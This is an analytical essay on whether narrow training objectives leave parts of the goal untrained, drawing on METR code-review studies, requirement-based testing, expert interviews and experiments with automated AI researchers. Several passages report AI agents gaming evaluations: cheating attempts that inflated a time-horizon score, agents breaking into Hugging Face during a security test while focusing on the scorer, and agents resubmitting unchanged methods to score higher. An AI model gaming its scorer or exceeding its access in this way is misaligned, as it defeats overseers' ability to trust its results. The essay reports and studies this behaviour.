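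Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information an objective can contain, some objective of that size does better than an uninformed agent when optimisation is suitably limited, provided that some uninformed choices turn out better than others. Developers already limit optimisation when they penalise a model for drifting from its earlier version or stop training early. The theorem doesn't specify where to set the limit, and setting it too low prevents the model from gaining useful abilities.

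These results concern objectives that nobody updates. They also don't show how a trained model behaves once developers fix its weights and deploy it, because the model may no longer be optimising the objective. Evidence about real systems therefore has to come from measurement.

### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers would accept

Software is a good place to look because an experienced maintainer can judge, in a reasonable time, many of the qualities that tests omit. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 tasks for which the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average. The model passed the maintainers' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

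METR then reviewed the code. It counted a submission as complete only if the core functions worked, the agent had written adequate tests and documentation, the formatting met the project's standards, and no other fault would have kept the code out of the project. METR concluded that scoring by tests overestimates what agents can do. The study covered 18 tasks and a single model, which was enough to show that the problem existed but not to measure it precisely.

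In the follow-up, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all 95 issues and five models, the success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when tests did, after a correction for the maintainers' strictness. The gap was much the same when any patch that maintainers considered at least 80 per cent complete was accepted, so small objections in the final review don't explain it.

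Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this error in a small sample of patches that had failed the tests. Out of 27 issues, it found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, far too few to close the gap.

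If omitted qualities suffer more as systems get better at passing tests, the gap between success on tests and success as judged by maintainers should widen with newer models. METR found some evidence of this, but it is too uncertain to settle the question. Success as judged by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than success on the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

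Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed in a way that doesn't fit the simplest reading of the theorem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed them, but maintainers often rejected the new patches for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality, so the omitted attribute got better, at least for a while. Anthropic may have trained for quality directly, or quality may have improved along with general programming skill.

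Because METR scored only finished models, its studies don't show whether training on tests makes code worse. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on some of its material. Contamination is unlikely to have produced METR's gap, however, since a memorised copy of an accepted human patch should be about as likely to satisfy a maintainer as to pass the tests.

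A model can also pass a check without doing the task, and the measurement then depends on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026, the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. This difference of about 24 times means that the automatic score had largely stopped measuring what METR wanted to know, and METR did not consider the figures robust. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

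### Many requirements instead of one objective

If any single objective omits part of the goal, a developer could train a model on many objectives and check whether success on them carries over to others. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) develops this idea mathematically. It expresses the intended goal as a collection of requirements, each with its own loss, set of situations and threshold for acceptable loss.

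The main example is a self-driving car. The goal is to drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to write that as a loss, so developers train the car to predict what human drivers do. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so a good imitator will too. Averaging the loss causes a worse problem. Rare hazards hardly affect the average, whereas a model can lower its loss a little by more accurately predicting the spread of drivers' positions on a wide road.

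Suppose a driving model gives equal probability to hitting an obstacle and steering round it. If the human driver steered round it, the loss for that moment is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If such hazards make up one prediction in 100,000, they add only about 0.000007 to the average loss. A second model that always steers round obstacles, but does worse by 0.00001 on every ordinary prediction, would have a higher average loss, so minimizing average loss would select the first model even though it hits half the obstacles.

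Separate requirements prevent this exchange. One could cap the imitation loss in ordinary traffic, and another could cap the collision rate at 1 per cent on a set of hazardous situations. A model that hits half the obstacles fails the second requirement, however well it predicts the position of cars on a wide road. Once it meets the first, further improvement in ordinary traffic brings no reward. Thresholds would also help the shop at the start of this section. If the system had to put at least five people on sales, increasing the number to 9.99 would bring no further reward.

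The developer can then hold some requirements back from training, much as she would hold back examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a procedure for estimating how much worse a finished model does on the full range of requirements than on those it trained with:

1. Draw N new requirements at random from the full range.
2. For each one, test the model on k new examples and calculate the average loss.
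3. If the average is above the threshold, square the excess. Otherwise record zero.
4. Average these results over the N requirements.
5. Repeat the procedure with N random draws from the training requirements, using new examples, and subtract the second average from the first.

A car that collides in half the hazardous situations, when the limit is 0.01, contributes an excess of 0.49 and a squared excess of 0.24. Their first theorem gives the numbers needed to bring the estimate within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ, when all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1:

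N = 8 × ln(4/δ) / ε², and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, N is 8 × ln 80 / 0.01, which rounds up to 3,506, and k is 10. The developer needs 3,506 new requirements. She tests both groups, so she needs 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

An error of 0.1 is large because a model that missed every requirement by 0.3 would have an average squared excess of only 0.09, so the procedure might not distinguish it from a perfect one. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. A more efficient method needs fewer examples, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can manage with far fewer requirements in the worst case.

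A less ambitious test needs far fewer examples. Suppose the developer draws 60 requirements, tests the model on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes all 60. A model that misses more than a tenth of all requirements by over 0.1 then has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted. A good model may still fail through bad luck on a borderline requirement.

All these guarantees assume that someone has chosen a fixed distribution of requirements and can draw from it independently. The model must also be finished before the draw. A developer who changes it in response to the results needs new requirements to test it again. If the distribution contains nothing about cyclists, a car could pass every test and still drive dangerously near them. The omission has moved from the objective to the list of requirements, where it may be easier to notice, since people find it easier to add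 a missing requirement than to write a perfect formula. But several thousand requirements would offer little protection if they mostly repeated one another, even though the resulting figure would look impressive.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this and suggest that an AI system could write the requirements and search for missing ones, though they warn that this system might share blind spots with the model under test. They also have a method for training on many requirements, which gives more weight in each round to those the model is failing. The method assumes that a single model could meet all the requirements by some margin, and that ordinary training reliably finds an improvement however the requirements are weighted. Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. It remains an open problem how many requirements a model must learn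 from before it satisfies the rest.

### When easily measured goals gain ground

The same trade-off may affect a whole society. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning rewards from comparisons, worries that AI will help people pursue goals they can measure much more than goals they can't. For example, a police force can train a system to reduce reported crime because reports are easy to count. It is harder to train a system to make people safer, and reports may fall only because victims have stopped coming forward. Until now, almost all long-term planning has depended on human reasoning, which can serve either kind of goal. If machine reasoning becomes powerful and cheap to run but mostly serves measurable goals, those goals may increasingly shape the future.

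Richard Ngo, one of the researchers who described the claw that hid the ball, objected that a system with a detailed understanding of the world doesn't need trial and error to work out how to make a city safer. He also thought developers would probably train systems to reason well on short tasks and then apply them to long ones, and he saw little reason for such systems to favour measurable goals. Christiano replied that it is the developers who rely on trial and error. They don't understand what a system is doing, so they choose among systems by results, and they can choose well only where they can judge the results.

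Ngo expected training on a wide variety of instructions to produce a general motivation to follow instructions, including those whose success is hard to measure. He thought a motivation to reduce reported crime was much less likely to carry over, because reducing reports over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing them over ten years. Christiano thought that "do what the person giving the instruction would rate highly" fits the same training at least as well. A system that followed instructions without regard to its ratings would probably earn lower ones, so training would tend to select against it. The behaviour produced by the two motivations would differ only where the rater can't see what happened.

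Ngo's best argument is based on the difference between measurements that are practical to use in training and those that are practical once a system is in use. A decision to keep or withdraw a system may need only one thorough investigation, which can take a year. A system that has never trained on the investigation won't have learned to game it. Christiano agreed that the distinction was useful but expected a smaller difference, since developers could plausibly collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans to train on. Developers would also be selecting systems by keeping those that did well in the investigations, and success over one year doesn't guarantee success over a hundred.

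The reviews by METR's maintainers are a small example of what Ngo means. They are more thorough than the tests but too slow for training. Even so, a maintainer reading a patch can't tell how it will hold up after years of changes, so her review also leaves out part of the goal.

Ngo also doubted that institutions are under much pressure to chase numbers, since politicians ignore most of what economists recommend for raising GDP, one of their most prominent measures. Christiano pointed instead to companies, whose long-term aim of making money matches measures they can check every month. Charities also seemed to him more effective when they have a clear figure to improve.

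Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about whether AI is unusual in this respect. Ngo observed that someone writing a few centuries ago could have had the same worry about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano thought machine reasoning might serve some long-term goals and not others, but he saw no way that physical power could. His scenario describes what happens if techniques for training systems on hard-to-measure goals fail, though he expected that they would probably succeed.

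## Which abilities narrow objectives fail to train

A narrow objective can leave skills untrained without making anything worse. Suppose the bug-repairing model never cheats on its tests and its code stays as readable as before. It still gets no practice at deciding which bugs matter, or when to stop patching a module and rewrite it, because no test scores those decisions. The claim is that skills improve more slowly when no available objective rewards them, even if the system never games its objective.

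Gradient descent gives a reason to expect this. If a weight affects only the decision to rewrite a module, and no training task depends on that decision, the slope of the reward with respect to that weight is zero and training doesn't change it. In real networks, however, the weights that affect this decision probably also affect bug repair, so practice at repairs may improve both. The claim is therefore only that unrewarded skills improve slowly, and whether it holds depends on how much they gain from the training of other skills.

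### Missing data and missing memory

Two other explanations predict many of the same weaknesses. One is that the training data lacks examples. People rarely write down why they gave up on a project, and published papers mostly describe the experiments that worked. If good records of such decisions existed, next-token prediction could train the skill without a new objective.

Models also don't keep learning on the job. A new employee spends her first months finding out which parts of the code break and whose advice to trust. A deployed model usually has fixed weights, so it can keep new information only in its notes and its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run his own company, Safe Superintelligence, emphasised this in his November 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that people know far less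 than the imagined all-purpose AI and rely on continual learning instead. He pictured a future system as a brilliant 15-year-old who still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

| Explanation | Where models should be weak | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| No objective rewards the skill | Tasks without a usable score, including short ones | A way to score the skill |
| Missing data | Tasks that people rarely record, with or without a score | Records of people doing them |
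| Missing memory or learning during use | Long tasks that depend on earlier events, with or without a score | A way to retain what the model learns |

Running a company has no usable score, leaves few records of how people made their decisions, and takes years. Any of these could explain why a model does it badly, so the failure is poor evidence for one explanation over the others. Comparing tasks that differ in only one of these respects would give better evidence.

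### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on difficult tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

Sutskever offered two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or developers may be too focused on test scores. Pretraining uses all the available text, so it requires few choices, but someone has to design each reinforcement learning task. Sutskever suspected that developers took inspiration for these tasks from the tests they wanted a new model to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, their scores would then rise faster than the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

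To illustrate this, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve set problems within a time limit. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but even more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

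The comparison is better evidence about the students' talent than about the effects of practice. Someone who does very well after 100 hours is probably more talented than someone who needed 10,000, and talent would explain the better career. The story doesn't show that the extra 9,900 hours harmed the student who practised more, or that they would have harmed the other. Sutskever himself attributed the 100-hour student's success to an "it" factor, which makes his argument mainly about the learner. A system that generalised well could pick up good judgement even while training on a narrow objective, whereas one that generalises "dramatically worse than people", as he put it, learns little beyond what the objective scores.

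Patel said developers could either keep adding training tasks until they covered good taste in software as well as competition puzzles, or look for a method that learns more from each task. Sutskever thought people were proof that such a method exists. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel, because she can already sense how badly she is doing. People also learn algebra and programming robustly, and evolution can't have prepared them for those, though it might have prepared them for driving by giving them good eyesight.

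Another possible cause of the economic lag is that companies take time to adopt new tools. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued this in an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei*. He also pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Patel was unconvinced. He said that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee is harder to vet and slower to brief than a copy of a model. If models could do the work, he argued, adopting them should be easier than hiring.

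### Amodei's doubt about tasks without a check

In the same interview, Amodei gave a 90 per cent chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to events such as a war over Taiwan. The rest was his "little bit of fundamental uncertainty" about tasks that nobody can verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

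These tasks are hard to verify for different reasons. A Mars mission has a clear outcome, but learning it takes years and costs billions. A laboratory can test whether a gene-editing method works, so the difficult part of discovering CRISPR was seeing that something was worth testing. Competent readers can disagree indefinitely about whether a novel is good. A cheaper or faster check would help with the mission, but it wouldn't help a biologist decide what to test.

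Patel objected that the emphasis on verification suggested a lack of faith in the models' ability to generalise, since people are good at both verifiable tasks and other tasks. Amodei replied that he was almost sure of success because models were already generalising substantially from verifiable tasks to others. He compared this with early language models, which generalised badly when trained on a narrow collection of fiction and well when trained on a wide sample of the internet. In the pessimistic case he could imagine, many abilities would carry over but some would not. He gave no measurements of how much had carried over so far, so his reply rests on his own experience, and he has both unusual access and a commercial interest.

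### How judgement might improve without a check

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes gives a more detailed account of what might be missing. He imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. AlphaZero also improves without new data, but it relies on a chess simulator that recognises checkmate with perfect accuracy. AlphaProof relies on proof-checking software in the same way.

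People built mathematics without software to check their proofs. Byrnes thinks this was possible because people can sense whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know, an ability he calls discernment. People can also use discernment to judge an argument in moral philosophy, a military strategy or a business plan, none of which software can check.

Quintin Pope, another AI safety writer whom Byrnes quotes, gives a simpler condition for a system to teach itself. The system must be better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. It can then write many answers, score them and train on the best, as Motwani and colleagues' story-writing model did.

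Byrnes agrees that this is part of it, but says that it leaves out how discernment itself improves. Suppose that out of every 100 answers a model writes, 10 are right, 80 are obviously wrong, and 10 are wrong in a way that the model never notices. If it trains on the answers it approves of, it soon stops writing the obviously wrong ones, and half of its answers are right, up from 10 per cent. Further rounds of training can't raise that share unless the model first becomes a better judge, because it approves equally of the right answers and the errors it doesn't notice. Byrnes argues that people do become better judges, and that someone who thinks about mathematics for years gets better at recognising which ideas are sound and important, even without an outside source of correct answers.

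Byrnes also argues that the improvements have to accumulate. A person can permanently discard a belief that makes no sense, and scientists in a healthy field remove refuted ideas from their textbooks. A chatbot can correct a mistake during a conversation, but the correction is usually lost when the conversation ends. Writing when OpenAI's o1 was recent, Byrnes claimed only that publicly available models did not yet select ideas in a way that accumulated to any significant degree. He did not deny that they had discernment. This part of his argument supports missing memory as an explanation as much as missing rewards.

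Byrnes argues that research depends on discernment as well as experiments, because a researcher needs discernment to decide which experiment to run and what the result means. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Byrnes also considers the cynical view that people lack discernment too. On this view, philosophy, economics and military strategy are a mess because they lack a source of correct answers, and generals abandon old tactics only after enough disasters. He finds some truth in this view but thinks it is far too strong.

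Mathematics is the most favourable case Byrnes could have chosen. Even without proof software, mathematicians could have a colleague check a proof line by line, and a single counterexample could disprove a conjecture. Their judgement therefore improved with a good deal of feedback. In a field where errors seldom come to light, people may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Byrnes also doesn't explain how discernment improves, so a developer couldn't build it from his description.

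### AI research with a number to raise

AI research includes both kinds of task, and the same models now attempt both. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI system. The goal is fixed, because the code must keep passing the same correctness checks and is scored on how fast it runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions readers that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and not to expect a similar gain in real training. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

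Agents have also done well at finding new training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored the agents on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic calls the project open-ended, which is true of the methods the agents could try, but people chose the problem and how to score it.

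A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, which went onto a shared leaderboard. Three to five benchmarks contributed to the score. On each benchmark, the result was:

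share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

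The top method for each kind of misbehaviour also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise in this way. This is direct evidence that widening an objective, even from one test to a few, can change what training achieves.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try repeatedly while the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, against 20 per cent for the average human proposal, but their best method did only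 20 per cent better than the best human one. The agents also mostly refined methods already favoured in the literature. On flattery, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same published technique.

The monitoring system caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, so only undetected cheating could have affected the results.

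### AI research without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no score to raise. It took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate computing budget to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

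Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' initial ideas also resembled those of the original authors.

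Both agents stopped exploring too soon when their early experiments disappointed. One was studying how to control the personas that language models adopt. It had planned 42 hours of exploration, but settled on a method after 5 hours and never tried its other ideas. The other was studying how to detect when data in tables has changed since a model was trained. It tried six approaches on small datasets and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which a reviewer called a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

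The agents could also request reviews from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may therefore be better at judging research than at doing it, which is Pope's condition for a system to train itself. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

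*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on vague, hard-to-supervise research tasks, agents could produce convincing work containing systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. A reward based on reviewers' approval would then reinforce these errors along with the good work.

Missing memory explains part of what went wrong. The agents lost track of limits on length and exploration time as earlier instructions dropped out of the context window. A software fault also wiped an agent's context 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the resulting papers, though the run with more resets received the lower score. Missing memory is less likely to explain the most damaging decisions, because the agents made them within the first hours. Missing data may explain the unspent budgets. The agents learned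 from text by people, who can't read and revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, so the agents may have been poor at judging how much they could do in the time available.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed. Almost everything else differed. Chen's agents worked in teams of five with software built for their task, while Kirgis's used a general-purpose program called OpenClaw. Chen's had to improve small models, and Kirgis's had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, which many competent researchers fail to do. Chen's agents were scored on a benchmark, while Kirgis's were judged by reviewers who knew that an AI had written the papers and who had themselves spent months answering the same questions in their own way.

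Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their study covered only two papers and that several of its lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software. That agent found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited.

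Better matching would still leave another problem, because a score helps an agent while it works as well as while it trains. Chen's agents could try 150 methods and keep the best, so they needed less judgement about which one was promising. The leaderboard also showed an agent starting a fresh session what had already worked. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or the test too weak. Their failure shows that they judged this poorly, but not that the cause was the lack of a training objective that rewarded such judgement.

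A more informative experiment would train two copies of a model on the same material, reward only one for good research decisions, and then test both on new questions without a score. A simpler one would give the same agents the same question with and without a score, to separate the effect of having a score while working from the effects of the task and the reviewer.

### Time horizons in different fields

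If checkable skills improve faster, performance should differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In mathematics contests, science questions and programming, the best models at the time could complete tasks that take people roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate.

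With exponential growth, a field whose horizon is 50 times shorter needs only 5.6 doublings to reach the other field's current level. At four months per doubling, this takes just under two years, which matches METR's estimate of how far computer use was behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

These differences are weak evidence for the claim, because every benchmark in the comparison had a score. Computer use lagged even though it could be scored. METR mentions one possible reason unrelated to rewards, which is that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75 per cent of the failures examined on one benchmark. Self-driving also has a natural measure, the distance between failures, but measuring it requires real driving.

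The comparison also leaves out most of the work that would test the claim. METR notes that almost every benchmark consists of tasks that are easy to score, which developers can readily use for reinforcement learning. It expects real tasks in the same fields to be harder. The benchmarks also barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

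Horizons in software have grown much longer since then. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. But that figure comes from a narrow range of tasks, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026 version) describes as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

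### Progress on tasks that are hard to check

Some of the best evidence against the claim comes from Anthropic's records of its own staff at work. To measure research judgement, the company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

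Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have done better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Their overall success rate would therefore depend on how often researchers make weak moves. If three moves in four were strong, a model that won 20 per cent of the time against those and 64 per cent against the rest would win 31 per cent overall. So the models were getting better at correcting a session that was about to go wrong, but they were still well short of matching a researcher who was working well.

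Anthropic also tracked how often Claude completed a programming session without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer did not know what the answer would look like, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is evidence against the idea that such skills must improve slowly. Many staff had considered Claude's code worse than their colleagues' in late 2025, but now thought it was about as good. Anthropic suggests that models may learn research taste just as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles, which they once failed at.

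An open-ended problem can still have an answer that is easy to check. In Anthropic's main example, an upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Although nobody could have told Claude in advance where to look, anyone could check the fix by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. Another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, so the 76 per cent may partly reflect what Claude considers good work. A developer could also use that judge to supply a reward in training, and an available objective would then reward the skill.

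## The arguments on whether progress in one area spreads to others

Claude may have made its recent gains on open-ended programming problems because practice on bugs with a test suite taught it diagnostic skills that also help when nobody knows what the answer will look like. Or Anthropic may have found rewards for open-ended work and trained Claude on those directly. Progress spreads in both cases, but if each new area needs its own reward, it will stop wherever developers can't build one.

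An advance in one area could lead to advances elsewhere by three main routes:

- **Shared objective:** a system has one broad aim and uses every new skill to serve it.
- **Shared representation:** a model trained on broad data learns structure that many tasks use, even if its loss is narrow.
- **Shared method:** developers take a recipe that worked in one area and apply it again in the next.

### One aim that can use any skill

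A woman who runs a bakery takes an evening course in statistics to understand her father's medical results. A month later, she uses it to predict how many loaves she will sell on a rainy Tuesday. Nobody trained her to forecast bread sales, but she wants the bakery to do well and noticed that her new skill would help.

This argument assumes that the system has an aim that many kinds of activity can serve, that it detects when a new skill would serve that aim, and that the skill works outside the setting where the system learned it. The first assumption is false for a chess program, because nothing it could learn about bread or medicine would help it win.

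A broad aim gives a system a reason to use a skill in a new area, but it doesn't make the skill work there. A baker who learns the violin won't get better at forecasting her sales, however much she cares about her bakery. Even if the reward hypothesis is right and a single reward can express an aim as broad as running a bakery, a system could earn that reward by learning each part of the job separately.

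The broad aim also doesn't have to be the training objective. The baker's ambition is a learned goal, and a language model trained on narrow losses and rewards can get a broad aim from an instruction such as "keep this shop profitable". The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a fairly broad aim and strong engineering skills, but they still lacked research judgement.

### Structure that many tasks share

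The argument from shared representation puts the breadth in the data:

1. The training data covers many areas.
2. Those areas have structure in common, such as arithmetic, cause and effect, or the order of steps in a plan.
3. A model can lower its loss more easily by learning this structure once than by learning it again for each area.
4. Training that improves the structure in one area therefore improves performance in the others that use it.

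Pretraining satisfies the first premise, and the second is clearly true of some areas, such as physics and engineering. The third is doubtful because a large network might have enough capacity to learn a separate set of tricks for each area, in which case practice in one would do little to improve performance in another.

Amodei gave Patel an example of a model that had learned something shared. He described giving early language models new lists of house sizes and prices, which they would continue by doing a rough linear regression (fitting a straight line to the numbers). If a house of 1,000 square feet cost $200,000 and one of 1,500 cost $300,000, such a model should put one of 1,800 at about $360,000. This is a recollection rather than a measurement. The training text must have contained plenty of similar tables, but a model that can continue a new list has learned more than the lists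 it was trained on.

The example fits a view that Amodei has held since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It argues that clever new techniques matter little, and that seven things matter a lot:

- the amount of computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, which must cover a broad range
- the length of training
- an objective that can "scale to the moon"
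- two further conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable

Amodei's two examples of such an objective were the pretraining loss and reinforcement learning towards a goal, with the reward coming from either an exact check, as in mathematics and programming, or human judgement. He didn't define the phrase, but it seems to mean that the objective keeps rewarding improvement as the system grows and trains for longer. A fixed set of school mathematics problems doesn't do this, because once a model solves a problem on every attempt, no attempt earns any credit and the developer needs harder problems.

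An objective can pass this test and still be extremely narrow. A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so winning remains a useful reward long after the program is better than every human player. The hypothesis therefore requires broad data and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement, even if that objective is narrow.

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now repeating the history of pretraining, where broader data brought generalisation. Developers started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He said that each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to contest scores, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. These results show that reinforcement learning keeps improving a model on the tasks it is trained on, but not that the improvement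 spreads to other tasks. Amodei's argument that it does spread relies mainly on the comparison with pretraining.

One weakness of that comparison is that, as Sutskever noted, pretraining could use all the available text, but somebody has to design each reinforcement learning task. Tasks that can be checked automatically are the easiest to build, so the range of tasks may stay lopsided for much longer than the range of text did.

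Patel raised a different objection, based on Richard Sutton's views. He argued that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need specially built training environments to master Excel or a web browser, and asked why companies build environments to teach models Slack if models are becoming good at learning on the fly. Amodei replied that he couldn't speak for other companies, but that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise, rather than coverage of every skill. He granted that models need far more data than people, trillions of words' worth, and suggested that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a network starts from random weights, unlike a brain. He called this a real puzzle but guessed that it wouldn't matter.

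A developer who wanted a model with general office skills would build the same Slack training environment as one who only wanted a model that could use Slack, so the environment's existence can't settle whether progress in one area spreads to others. Training a model on a dozen office programs and testing it on a thirteenth would be more informative.

### One recipe, applied area by area

Ngo drew a closely related distinction in his 2020 essay series *AGI Safety from First Principles*. In a task-based approach, developers train systems separately for each kind of task. In a generalisation-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no specific training because it generalises from earlier experience. Ngo compared the task-based approach to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere, although people had to design a separate way of using it for each job. His main example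 of generalisation was humans, who can do mathematics and run companies although evolution never selected them for those skills. He thought a job like chief executive would probably require generalisation because it offers little data to train on.

The task-based approach can still spread progress widely. AlphaZero used the same learning procedure for chess, shogi and Go but learned each game separately, so nothing it learned about chess had to help it at Go. The argument from shared method depends on two assumptions, that such a procedure works wherever developers can supply a suitable objective and enough practice, and that each area needs its own objective and practice. If both hold, progress reaches areas in the order that people build objectives for them. Developers would begin with the easy areas, so progress would look rapid at first and then slow down as they reached work that nobody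 knows how to score.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how general ability could arise from many specialised AI services, without any single general system. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it, such as translation or recognising objects in photographs. In his account, general intelligence is a growing collection of tiles that includes services for developing new services.

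The collection needs a way to send each task to the right tile. Drexler suggests embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar things have similar lists. Each service gets an embedding, and so does each request:

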